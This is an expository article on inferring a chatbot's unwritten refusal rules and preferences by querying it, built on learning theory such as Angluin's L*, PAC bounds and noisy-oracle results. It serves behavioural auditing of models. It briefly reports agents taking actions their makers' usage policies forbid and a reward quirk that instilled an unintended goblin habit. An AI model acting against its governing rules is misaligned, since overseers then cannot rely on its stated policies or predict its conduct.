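# Recovering an AI system's implicit rules and preferences by asking it questions

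## What it means to recover a rule or a preference by asking

A chatbot grants some requests and declines others, and when it has to choose between two outcomes, it tends to favour some kinds over others. Its developer writes down some of the rules and preferences it follows. But the large language model behind a chatbot gets its behaviour from training on text and rewards, which also leaves it with rules and preferences that appear in no document. To recover them by questioning, a researcher gives the model chosen cases, records its answers, and works out which rule or ranking best accounts for them. Learning theorists developed the mathematics of this method in the 1980s for a truthful teacher whose answers never change. Researchers now apply versions of it to language models, whose answers vary with wording, context and chance. The hard part is deciding what can be concluded from a given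 set of answers.

### Written rules and working rules

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Neither company claims that its models conform to these documents. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives four reasons why its models may not. Training can lag behind the text, which usually aims up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour inconsistent with the text, and it cannot cover every situation. Finally, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not live up to the document, and they expect the text to be unclear or even contradictory in places.

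*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how often OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec. It uses 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the spec, with another model grading the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise. Still, the best of these models failed about one in nine cases, even though the prompts are everyday ones with no tricks.

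*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post, offers a looser comparison. It tested 16 models on tasks, and every model took actions that its own maker's usage policy forbids, at rates ranging from 2% to 79% of runs. Usage policies mostly tell customers what they may do, so a model that violates one has not necessarily broken a rule written for the model.

Even a perfectly obedient model would need rules of its own where its written specification doesn't settle what to do. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the Model Spec into 405 rules and confirmed five inconsistencies by hand. In one, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to reply with only code. One rule requires the model to leave alone whatever the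 user did not ask to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. If the model regularly follows the same one, it has a working rule that the Model Spec does not contain. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that ambiguous or incomplete specifications leave models more room to choose which value to put first.

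Some preferences are not connected to any written rule. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than outputs for the same problem that did not. Nobody had intended this, and the habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy instructions.

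### Why question the model

The documentation tells an outsider only what the developer wants. An outsider can't even tell which wording shaped a particular model because, as Xie and colleagues note, the version of the specification used in training is unknown. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models adhere to the published text. Such reports would help, but they would cover only written rules.

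The other alternative is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to reply. In principle, these contain whatever produces the behaviour. Outsiders rarely have access to them for commercial models, which they reach through an interface that only takes and returns text. Those who do have access must still show that a pattern in the activations drives what the model does, and to show that they have to study its behaviour.

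Ordinary software poses the same problem. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) describes a program that is supposed to read JSON, a standard text format for data. The investigator knows that the program implements some variant of the standard, but does not know where it deviates and has no source code. The investigator can only run the program on chosen inputs and see which ones it accepts. Questioning a chatbot requires no more access than that, and the same questions can be put to competing products. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) audited 27 models from six families, all through the developers' public interfaces.

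### The vocabulary

Much of the terminology follows *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which treats the problem as identifying an unknown set from a known list of candidates.

The *target* is the rule or preference ordering the questioner is trying to recover, such as a chatbot's actual rule for declining questions about medicines. The *oracle* is whatever answers the questions, in this case the chatbot. A *hypothesis* is the questioner's current guess at the target, such as "it declines whenever someone asks for a dose", and is drawn from a fixed class of possible rules.

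In a *membership query*, the questioner asks whether the rule accepts a particular case. For example, the questioner can ask a chatbot for the adult dose of a sedative and see whether it declines. In an *equivalence query*, the questioner asks whether a whole hypothesis is correct, such as "do you decline exactly those requests that ask for a dose?" If it is not, the answer includes a *counterexample*, an input for which the hypothesis and the target rule give different results, such as a dose question that the chatbot answers because the user claims to be a nurse. In Angluin's framework, the oracle may return any counterexample, and a sound method has to work with whichever one it returns. Membership queries are easy to put to a chatbot, but equivalence queries are not, because there is no guarantee that a chatbot can compare a proposed rule with its own behaviour over every possible request.

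A *forced choice* offers two options and allows no tie, refusal or "it depends": the questioner asks whether the chatbot would sooner give one user a thorough answer or two users a brief one, and accepts only "A" or "B". This is how researchers usually ask about preferences, and it is a membership query in different clothes. Angluin's own illustration happens to have the right form. Her target is the set of all ordered pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second, and each membership query presents a pair and asks whether it belongs. Put outcomes in place of hands and "the chatbot prefers" in place of "beats", and the target becomes a preference ordering. (Later researchers go further and fit a number, a utility, to each outcome.)

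### A refusal rule with ten features

Suppose that ten yes/no features describe every request a chatbot can receive, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible requests. Suppose also that the chatbot refuses exactly when certain features have certain values. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction because all of its conditions must hold. The questioner knows that the rule has this form but not which features are in it.

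The questioner starts with one request that the system refused. It names a prescription drug, asks for a dose, comes from a user who does not claim to be a clinician, and has some value for each of the seven other features. The questioner then flips one feature, leaves the other nine unchanged, and sends the new request.

| Feature | In the refused request | Reply after flipping it | Conclusion |
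|---|---|---|---|
| Names a prescription drug | yes | answered | must be yes |
| Asks for a dose | yes | answered | must be yes |
| User claims to be a clinician | no | answered | must be no |
| Asks for a diagnosis | no | refused | irrelevant |
| Is in English | yes | refused | irrelevant |
| Asks for bullet points | yes | refused | irrelevant |
| Mentions a deadline | no | refused | irrelevant |
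| Contains a swear word | no | refused | irrelevant |
| Has a file attached | no | refused | irrelevant |
| Opens the conversation | yes | refused | irrelevant |

The same reasoning applies to every row. The original request met all the rule's conditions, so the flipped request meets all of them except possibly one on the flipped feature. If the chatbot still refuses, the rule has no condition on that feature. If it now answers, the rule requires the feature's original value. After ten questions, the questioner knows the exact rule, which is to refuse when the request names a prescription drug, asks for a dose, and does not come from a self-declared clinician. The questioner has seen the chatbot's response to eleven requests and can now predict its response to all 1,024.

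No method can guarantee finding the rule in fewer than ten questions after the first refusal. Given that refusal, each of the ten features either matters, in which case the rule requires the value it had there, or does not matter, which leaves 2¹⁰ candidate rules. A yes/no answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining candidates. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, states the general bound: in the worst case, a deterministic method needs at least log₂ of the number of candidate rules, here log₂ 1,024 = 10. The ten questions, each of which flips one feature, can all be asked at once, so the questioner does not need *active selection*, the choice of each question in light of earlier answers.

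This method has two limitations. The first is that it starts from a refusal, which can be hard to find. The rule in the table has three conditions, so the chatbot refuses one request in eight, and trying requests at random finds a refusal after about eight attempts. A rule with conditions on all ten features refuses only one request in 1,024. Each answered request then eliminates one candidate, so the search can take 1,023 questions. Angluin proves that the worst case for n features is 2ⁿ − 1 questions. With twenty features, it can therefore take more than a million questions to find the refusal, and only twenty more to work out the rule from it.

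If the questioner knows that features count towards refusal only when present, the case with every feature present always satisfies the rule and can serve as the starting point, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) explains. That doesn't work here because of the clinician condition, which means a request with all ten features would get an answer. The questioner could also find a refusal through an equivalence query, by proposing that the chatbot never refuses and receiving a refused request as the counterexample. But that requires an oracle able to answer such a query.

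The other problem is worse because the replies don't reveal it. Suppose that the chatbot refuses under the three conditions above *or* whenever the user asks for a diagnosis, so its rule is not a conjunction. Running the procedure from the same refused request gives the same ten replies as in the table. Turning on the diagnosis feature still produces a refusal, so the feature appears to have no effect. The questioner therefore settles on the three-condition rule, which predicts 128 refusals. The chatbot refuses 576 of the 1,024 requests, and the recovered rule misses 448 of those refusals.

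The method also fails from a different starting point. If a refused request meets the three conditions and also asks for a diagnosis, flipping any one feature leaves at least one half of the rule in force. The chatbot still refuses each time, and the questioner concludes that it refuses everything. A sequential version, which keeps each flip that doesn't end the refusal and then tries the next, would find only one half of the rule. For the exact methods, Angluin assumes that the language for describing hypotheses can express the target rule, and she calls the choice of that language crucial. With a real chatbot, the questioner has to guess which language to use.

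A preference ranking fits a set of forced choices only if the choices are *transitive*, meaning a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A questioner who assumes this and never asks the system to choose between A and C will report a ranking whether or not one exists.

### What the example takes for granted

Apart from the form of the rule, the ten-question method rests on three assumptions about the oracle, and later work tests each of them.

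**The procedure assumes that the same question always gets the same answer.** But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a borderline request once and answer it the next time. A single wrong reply wrongly adds a feature to the recovered rule or removes one. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. Repeating each question and taking the majority reply reduces random errors, but not errors that recur every time.

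**Recovering a rule by asking assumes that the answer depends only on the case, and not on its wording or setting.** But a real request is text, and removing a feature such as "asks for a dose" means rewriting the sentence. Angluin saw a similar difficulty with medical images, where a learning system might struggle to generate a simulated X-ray with exactly the features a question required. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* audited 27 models on ten scenarios, each in 21 wordings, and gave each model every wording twice with the options in opposite orders. The share of wordings on which a model chose the same principle both times ranged from 50% to 97%, depending on the model. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. The setting can also matter a great deal. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin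 mentions. Anyone who had questioned the model only under its default settings would have badly underestimated its habit of mentioning goblins.

**The answer reflects the rule that governs behaviour.** In the worked example, the questioner sends the request itself, so the reply is an instance of the behaviour under study. Describing the request and asking "would you refuse this?" is quicker, but the reply is then the chatbot's prediction about itself, which may be poor. Many questions about preferences force the researcher to rely on such predictions. A researcher who asks a model whether it would rather prevent a flood or cure a disease cannot make either happen as a result of the answer. A refusal in a chat window is also evidence only of how the model behaves in chat. To learn whether it would refuse when it has tools and a long task to finish, researchers have to observe it at such a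 task.

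## Exact learning from a truthful teacher, 1984 to 1992

Learning theorists began with an oracle for which all three of those assumptions hold. That left the purely mathematical problem of determining how many questions and how much computation it takes to recover a rule.

### Valiant's definition of learning

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) aims for a theory of learning as precise as the theory of mechanical calculation. He considers only rules that sort cases into yes and no, and gives the learner two sources of information. A routine called EXAMPLES returns a random case that the rule accepts, with each case turning up as often as it does in nature. A routine called ORACLE takes a case the learner chooses and returns 1 if the rule accepts it and 0 otherwise, so each call is a membership query. Valiant suggests that the oracle could be a human expert, a database of past observations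 or a deduction system.

He chose these two routines by ruling out two extremes. A teacher who could choose the sequence of examples might cheat by using two of them as the 0 and 1 of a binary code that spells out the whole program. A learner given no examples might face a rule that accepts only one case and have to search for it among all the others. The questioner had the same difficulty in finding a first refusal.

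Valiant allows the learner to find an approximate rule. The learner picks a number h and must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produce a rule that accepts nothing it should reject and misses at most 1/h of the cases it should accept, weighted by how often they occur. For a refusal rule with h = 20, at least 19 times in 20 the recovered rule never predicts a refusal where the system would comply, and it misses at most 5% of the refusals that occur in practice. The learner must also run in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow as a fixed power of h, the number of features and the size of the rule, but may not double with each added feature.

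Valiant uses an urn of marbles to explain why random examples can be enough. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble. He proves that, whatever their proportions, after 2h(S + ln h) draws the unseen types together make up less than 1/h of the urn, except with probability below 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new type, and that can happen only ten times.

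How much the questions add depends on the form of the rule. Valiant shows that EXAMPLES alone is enough to learn rules made of short either-or clauses that must all hold. His method uses both routines for rules that list alternative sets of features, where having every feature in any one set is enough. For rules in which each feature appears only once, his method needs no examples but needs more powerful oracles than the basic one.

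He also gives a reason to expect that no method works for every rule. A good cipher with a fixed key is easy to compute, but an attacker who sees encryptions of many messages of their choice still cannot feasibly work out how to imitate it. If such ciphers exist, then some rules that a short program can carry out cannot be recovered in any reasonable time, even from an oracle that answers every question truthfully.

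### Six kinds of question

Angluin's main criterion was stricter than Valiant's in that the questioner gets one final guess, which must be exactly right, but she allowed more kinds of question. The table applies her six types to a chatbot's refusals, using the hypothesis "it refuses requests that ask for a dose".

| Query | What the questioner asks | Counterexample if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
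| Membership | Do you refuse this particular request? | None |
| Equivalence | Do you refuse dose requests and nothing else? | An answered dose request, or a refused request of another kind |
| Subset | Do you refuse every dose request? | An answered dose request |
| Superset | Are all the requests you refuse dose requests? | A refused request that does not ask for a dose |
| Disjointness | Do you answer every dose request? | A refused dose request |
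| Exhaustiveness | Do you refuse everything except, perhaps, dose requests? | An answered request that does not ask for a dose |

Angluin also studies *restricted* versions of these queries, in which the oracle answers no without giving a counterexample. She expects real informants to make mistakes, but her algorithms assume they make none.

### Running L* by hand

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) shows that membership and equivalence queries are enough to recover any finite-state machine efficiently. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Angluin calls an oracle that answers both types of query a *minimally adequate teacher*. Her algorithm, L*, is short enough to run by hand.

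For example, a system might receive polite messages (p) and rude messages (r), and end the conversation at the second rude one. The questioner knows only that the system is a finite-state machine. In each membership query, the questioner sends a string of messages in a new conversation and asks whether the system has ended it. Once a conversation has ended, it stays ended regardless of any later messages.

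The questioner records the answers in an *observation table*. Each row represents a conversation so far, and each column a *suffix*, a string of further messages. Each entry records whether the system has ended the conversation after receiving the row's messages followed by the column's. If two conversations have identical rows, L* assumes they leave the machine in the same state until a new answer makes the rows differ.

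At the start, the only candidate state is the empty conversation and the only suffix is the empty one. The questioner also needs a row for each way of extending a candidate state by one message, to know where the machine goes next. It therefore queries the empty conversation, p and r, and the answer to all three is no.

Before proposing a machine, the questioner checks that the table is *closed* and *consistent*. A table is closed if every extension has the same row as some candidate state. It is consistent if candidate states with the same row still have matching rows after the same message is added to each. This small table passes both checks and yields a one-state machine that never ends the conversation. The questioner proposes this machine in an equivalence query, and the oracle rejects it with the counterexample rr.

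L* now adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the candidate states, so the candidates are the empty conversation, r and rr. Their extensions require four new queries: rr, rp, rrp and rrr. The system has ended all of these except rp. The table is still closed but no longer consistent. The empty conversation and r have the same row, a single "no", but adding one rude message to each gives r, which has not ended, and rr, which has, so they must be different states.

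L* deals with this by adding r, the suffix that separates them, as a second column. Three of the seven new entries are already known, because adding r to the empty conversation, to r and to rr gives r, rr and rrr, whose results are already in the table. The other four need new queries: pr, rpr, rrpr and rrrr.

| Conversation so far | Has it ended? | Has it ended after one more r? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
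| (empty) | no | no | no rude message yet |
| r | no | yes | one rude message |
| rr | yes | yes | ended |
| p | no | no | no rude message yet |
| rp | no | yes | one rude message |
| rrp | yes | yes | ended |
| rrr | yes | yes | ended |

The table now passes both checks and contains three different rows, so the hypothesis has three states. A rude message moves the machine from "no rude message yet" to "one rude message", and another moves it to "ended". Polite messages leave the state unchanged. The questioner proposes this machine, and the oracle says yes. The run took 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 distinct membership queries and two equivalence queries. (One of the eleven was unnecessary: since rr was a counterexample to "never ends", the questioner already knew that the system ends there.)

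L* works because if two conversations leave a machine in the same state, any suffix must have the same result after either one. If a suffix ends one conversation but not the other (Fernando and colleagues call this a distinguishing string), the two conversations must have left the machine in different states. The table therefore can't have more distinct rows than the smallest correct machine has states. Each counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so if that machine has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries.

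The lecture notes *DFA learning* also bound the number of membership queries, for a version of L* that uses fewer queries to process each counterexample. It makes at most m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n membership queries, where k is the number of different symbols and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For the polite-and-rude system, the bound is 30. A machine with 100 states, ten kinds of message and counterexamples up to 1,000 messages long would need at most about 111,000 membership queries and 100 equivalence queries. A program can ask another program that many questions. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, reports that L* has many applications, including in system design and verification.

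The membership queries alone would not have justified the final answer, because the same eleven replies also fit infinitely many other machines, including one that forgives the first rude message after ten polite ones. Only the second equivalence query ruled those machines out.

Fernando and colleagues (the team with the unknown JSON reader) reduce this dependence in one setting. Many programs that reject an input also reveal whether some continuation could have made it valid. The team's algorithm, PL*, uses this information, and they prove that it needs fewer queries than L* on any language where no continuation can make some inputs valid. In experiments, a version without equivalence queries still learned a range of practical formats accurately. The extra information would not help with the polite-and-rude system, because two more rude messages can end any unfinished conversation.

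### How many questions a rule can require

The ten questions about the refusal rule matched the log₂ lower bound exactly. If the questioner assumes nothing about the rule's form, the same formula gives a bound of 1,024 questions, one for each possible request, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide the requests into refused and answered. The questioner could predict the other 1,014 replies after ten questions only because they had assumed that the rule was a conjunction.

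Learning a rule from even a narrow class can take far more questions than log₂ of the class's size. Suppose a system ends a conversation only after one particular sequence of twenty polite and rude messages, which works as a password. There are 2²⁰ possible passwords, so the log₂ bound is 20 questions, and a machine with 22 states can carry out the rule. But finding the password is as hard as finding a lone refusal among requests with twenty features, and can take 2²⁰ − 1 membership queries. No way of choosing the guesses avoids this worst case. Angluin proved this by imagining an opponent who has not yet settled on a password and says no to every guess while at least two passwords remain.

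Equivalence queries do no better if every hypothesis must name a single password. If the questioner may also propose that the system *never* ends a conversation, as L* does automatically, one query reveals the password, just as proposing "never refuses" reveals a first refusal.

This is a special case of what Angluin calls the majority-vote strategy. The questioner lists all the candidate rules that fit the answers so far and proposes a rule that accepts a case whenever more than half of them do. Any counterexample rules out at least half of the list, so log₂ N equivalence queries are enough for N candidates. But the list is usually far too long to store, and the proposed rule may lie outside the original class. If the questioner can propose only rules from the class, some classes require N − 1 queries in the worst case, even when all six types of query are allowed.

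The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how many questions it takes to identify a rule in it. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys better measures. One of them, the teaching dimension, is the number of labelled cases a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest rule in the class.

Equivalence queries also repair the second failure of the ten-question method. When the chatbot refused under three conditions *or* whenever the user asked for a diagnosis, changing one feature at a time uncovered only half of the rule. Angluin's algorithm for such rules recovers both halves, provided that features count towards refusal only when present. The clinician feature has to be turned round, to "makes no claim to be a clinician". The run then goes as follows:

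1. The questioner proposes that the chatbot never refuses. Suppose the oracle returns a refused request that meets the three conditions, is in English and asks for bullet points.
2. The questioner removes the features one at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the refusal in place. Only the three conditions survive.
3. The questioner proposes the three-condition rule. The counterexample must be a refused request that this rule misses, so it asks for a diagnosis.
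4. Removing features from that request leaves only "asks for a diagnosis". The questioner proposes the rule with both alternatives, and the oracle says yes.

With n features and m alternatives, this takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries, or 3 and 20 here. Angluin proves that if the oracle answers no without giving a counterexample, some rules with 2n features and n + 1 alternatives require at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries. In 1992 Angluin, Frazier and Pitt gave an algorithm that uses the same two types of query to learn Horn rules, which are if–then rules with a single conclusion.

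Rules whose alternatives mix present and absent features are harder to learn, in computing time as well as in the number of questions. With k alternatives and n features, Valiant's approach takes time of about nᵏ. According to *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025), Blum and Rudich reduced this in 1992 to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ by adding membership queries. For 100 features and ten alternatives, nᵏ is 10²⁰, while 2ᵏ is about a thousand. No one improved on the 1992 result for small k until Alman and colleagues replaced k in the exponent with roughly its square root. Their method can handle roughly (log n)² alternatives in polynomial time, up from log n.

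The method uses membership queries to find all but at most 2k of the conditions in each alternative, then builds features around these partial alternatives for an existing learning algorithm. A feature set chosen in advance would not have worked, because it would have to grow exponentially with k to express all such rules. The method is faster than earlier ones, but it still needs an oracle that can answer equivalence queries.

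### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

Angluin doubted that even a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, so she described a practical substitute. The questioner draws cases at random, finds out how the target rule classifies each one, and compares the result with the hypothesis. Any case where the two disagree is a counterexample. If enough draws produce no counterexample, the questioner accepts the hypothesis.

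To work out how many draws are enough, let ε be the share of cases on which the questioner will tolerate error, and let δ be the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse hypothesis than that. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases survives q independent draws with probability below (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). The questioner may have to test several hypotheses, so Angluin allows a failure chance of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th. However many tests there are, these add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives the number of draws for the i-th test, rounded up:

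qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

With ε = δ = 0.05, the first test takes 74 draws, the second takes 88, and each later test takes about 14 more than the one before. At most 162 random conversations would replace the two equivalence queries in the L* run.

The result is now *probably approximately correct* (PAC) rather than exact. Under the modern definition, which Servedio (2025) gives in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the recovered rule disagrees with the target on at most a share ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike Valiant's original definition, this one allows errors in both directions.

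Random examples can also replace chosen questions. Servedio shows that any rule from the assumed class that fits (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random labelled cases meets the PAC standard, where N is the number of rules in the class. Ten features allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, since each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant. With ε = δ = 0.05, 280 random requests are enough. The ten chosen questions recovered the rule exactly, but they had to start from a refused request. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of N, a class twice as large needs only about 14 more examples. Finding a rule that fits all the examples can still take an impractical amount of computation.

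Both guarantees hold for any distribution of cases, but only if new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose that 1% of the conversations the questioner samples from contain two rude messages. The hypothesis "never ends" then has a 48% chance of fitting all 74 draws, in which case the questioner would accept it. The guarantee still holds, because the hypothesis is wrong on only 1% of those conversations and the guarantee allows 5%. If the same system then moves to a forum where 60% of conversations contain two rude messages, "never ends" is wrong on 60% of them. A larger sample from the original source would eventually expose the mistake, but the guarantees still wouldn't cover the forum.

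The password rule is an extreme case. By Servedio's formula, 338 random sequences of twenty messages are enough to meet the 95% standard, while finding the password for certain takes more than a million queries. But the questioner can meet that standard without seeing the password. Angluin's method for this class outputs the password if it appears in the sample, and otherwise names any sequence that did not appear. If the password is rare enough, naming the wrong one hardly affects the error rate. Someone who knows the real password can still end the conversation every time, even though the recovered rule predicts that it will continue.

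## Learning from mistaken answers and uncertain choices

The guarantees described so far fail if the oracle makes mistakes. Two bodies of theory deal with this. The first still assumes that the system has a definite rule and treats some answers as errors. The second, which began in psychology, assumes that the system picks A over B with some probability, so a question need not have one right answer. It tries to recover the scores that determine that probability.

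### Errors that repetition cures

Suppose that a chatbot's reply to any request matches its refusal rule 70% of the time, independently of its earlier replies. The questioner sends each request n times and takes the majority reply. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, says that the majority is wrong with probability at most

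e^(−2n(0.7 − 0.5)²) = e^(−0.08n)

For 99% confidence this must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(100)/0.08 = 4.605/0.08 = 57.6, which rounds up to 58 repetitions. The bound overestimates the number needed, and an exact binomial calculation gives 31.

A questioner who asks more questions needs more confidence in each answer. To get all ten replies in the refusal example right with 99% confidence, the questioner can allow each majority vote a 0.1% chance of error. That takes 87 repetitions per request, or 870 messages in total. The number of repetitions per question grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so even the 111,000 membership queries for a 100-state machine would need 203 repetitions each. It grows much faster as the replies get closer to random. If the chatbot follows its rule 51% of the time, the questioner needs 23,026 repetitions to be 99% confident in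 a single answer.

Sakakibara turned this idea into a general technique in 1991, according to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997). Repeating every query often enough converts an algorithm that needs a perfect oracle into one that works when the oracle makes independent errors.

The technique needs an oracle that is right more often than not on *each* question, not just on average. A chatbot might always apply its rule correctly to 95% of requests and always wrongly to the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is far above 70%, but sending it one of the requests it gets wrong 58 times produces the same wrong reply 58 times. Angluin and colleagues consider such persistent errors the harder case in general, because a questioner who gets varying answers can at least tell that something is wrong. A questioner can also turn varying answers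 into persistent ones by recording the first answer and never asking again, so any method that handles persistent errors handles both kinds.

### Errors that come back every time

Questions about borderline cases can make errors more common. In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to use membership queries to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Their algorithm searched for the boundary between digits, so it typically showed people something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7 and asked which it was. According to Angluin and colleagues, the attempt failed because the answers were so inconsistent.

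Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, study an oracle that cannot answer some questions but never answers incorrectly. For each possible case, a single biased coin flip determines whether the oracle always answers membership queries about it correctly or always replies "I don't know". The oracle answers all equivalence queries correctly. The learner is trying to recover an either-or refusal rule of the kind described in the previous section, in which features count towards refusal only when present. Learning theorists call such a rule a monotone DNF formula.

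With a perfect oracle, the questioner took a refused request and removed features one at a time for as long as the chatbot still refused. Gaps can block this descent. If every single removal leads to either an answered request or an "I don't know", the questioner can't tell whether the remaining features are all necessary. Angluin and Slonim's algorithm makes two changes:

1. Where gaps are common, it also tries removing two or more features at once, and continues from any refusal it finds. Single removals are enough if the oracle is silent on up to half of all cases, and removals of up to two features are enough up to 72%.
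2. It adds every unresolved case to the hypothesis as a tentative alternative. Equivalence queries later expose the false ones, and the algorithm deletes them.

Each descent then finds a genuine new alternative with probability at least one half. If the oracle is silent on half the cases, the expected number of queries grows as mn² for a rule with m alternatives over n features. For any fixed rate of silence below 100%, the algorithm very probably finishes in polynomial time. In *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Eiron (2002) go further and let the rate of silence approach 100% as the rule grows.

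The location of the gaps matters more than their number. Suppose the oracle gives no answer for any request that both names a drug and asks for a dose. These requests are only a quarter of all cases, but if every alternative in the rule includes both features, they include every request the chatbot refuses. The questioner then learns nothing from membership queries, and Angluin and Slonim point out that learning from equivalence queries alone takes exponential time. Random gaps do much less harm because the questioner can work around them using neighbouring cases.

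A small change lets the algorithm handle an oracle that sometimes reports a refused request as answered, provided the oracle never reports an answered request as refused. False reports of refusal are harder to handle because they can lead the descent past the true conditions.

Angluin and Slonim accepted that a realistic teacher would be least certain near the border of a concept, but expected that case to be harder to analyse. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) studied that case in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries* and proved that some rules can still be learned. One example is a region bounded by two flat surfaces, where the teacher may answer wrongly about any point close to either surface.

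### When an adversary chooses the errors

The 1997 paper replaces the coin with an adversary that chooses where the oracle fails. The only restriction is a limit, ℓ, on the number of such cases. If the oracle answers "I don't know" in those cases, n(m + ℓ) membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries are enough. For the refusal rule with two alternatives and ten features, five "I don't know" cases raise the bound from 20 membership queries to 70 and leave the three equivalence queries unchanged. These bounds assume that the recovered rule may classify the "I don't know" cases either way. Angluin and colleagues justify this with the example of the blurred digit, arguing that if a person can't say what the digit is, it doesn't matter how the rule classifies it. If the rule must also be right about those cases, the number of equivalence queries rises to m + ℓ + 1, or eight in this example.

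An oracle that gives false replies in ℓ cases is harder to deal with, but there is still a polynomial-time method, in which the questioner trusts counterexamples over replies. If a counterexample shows that the chatbot refuses a certain request, the questioner doesn't ask about requests that have the same features and more, because adding features can't undo a refusal under this kind of rule. If a counterexample shows that the chatbot answers a request that the hypothesis predicts it will refuse, at least one earlier reply must have been false. The questioner then permanently deletes the alternatives that caused the mistake.

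Angluin and colleagues extend the result to finite-state machines and decision trees, because both can include a short list of exceptions by growing somewhat larger. They treat lies and exceptions as closely related. An oracle that tells five lies about a simple rule gives the same membership answers as a truthful oracle for that rule with five exceptions, so only an equivalence query can distinguish them.

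This is a serious limitation for anyone questioning a chatbot, which can't be relied on to answer equivalence queries. The questioner can't tell from replies alone whether the chatbot is misapplying a simple rule in five cases or correctly following a rule with five exceptions. The difference doesn't matter for predicting its behaviour in those cases, but to describe the rule, the questioner has to decide how many exceptions to treat as mistakes before giving up on the simple version.

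Learners usually replace equivalence queries with random samples, and they can still learn when some of the sample labels are wrong. Angluin and Slonim cite two results from 1988. Angluin and Laird showed that if each label is wrong independently, with the same probability below one half, a sample of polynomial size still contains enough information to meet the PAC standard. Kearns and Li showed that if an adversary controls the errors, the learner can tolerate only an error rate on the order of ε, the share of cases the final rule may get wrong.

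### Two models of an uncertain choice

If a chatbot picks one charity over another in 60% of trials, the other 40% may not be mistakes, because there may be no right answer. Random utility models treat the split as evidence of how strongly the chatbot prefers one charity.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the first such model in 1927. Option A has a fixed utility a, and option B has a fixed utility b. At each comparison the system adds fresh Gaussian noise to both, with standard deviations s and t, and picks the option with the higher total. It picks A whenever the noise on B minus the noise on A is less than a − b. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of theirs, so

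P(A over B) = Φ((a − b)/√(s² + t²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. With a = 1, b = 0 and s = t = 1, this is Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.707), and the system picks A 76% of the time.

Bradley and Terry's model of 1952 gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing A to A's share of the combined strength. If the strengths are e^a and e^b, then

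P(A over B) = e^a/(e^a + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

With scores of 1 and 0, this gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%.

This is also a random utility model, but with a different noise distribution. Suppose the noise on each option falls below x with probability e^(−e^(−x)), which statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. To find the chance that A wins, take each value x that A's total could have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's total is below x, and integrate over x. Substituting v = e^(−x) reduces the integral to

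∫ e^a · e^(−v(e^a + e^b)) dv, from v = 0 to infinity

which equals e^a/(e^a + e^b), the Bradley–Terry formula.

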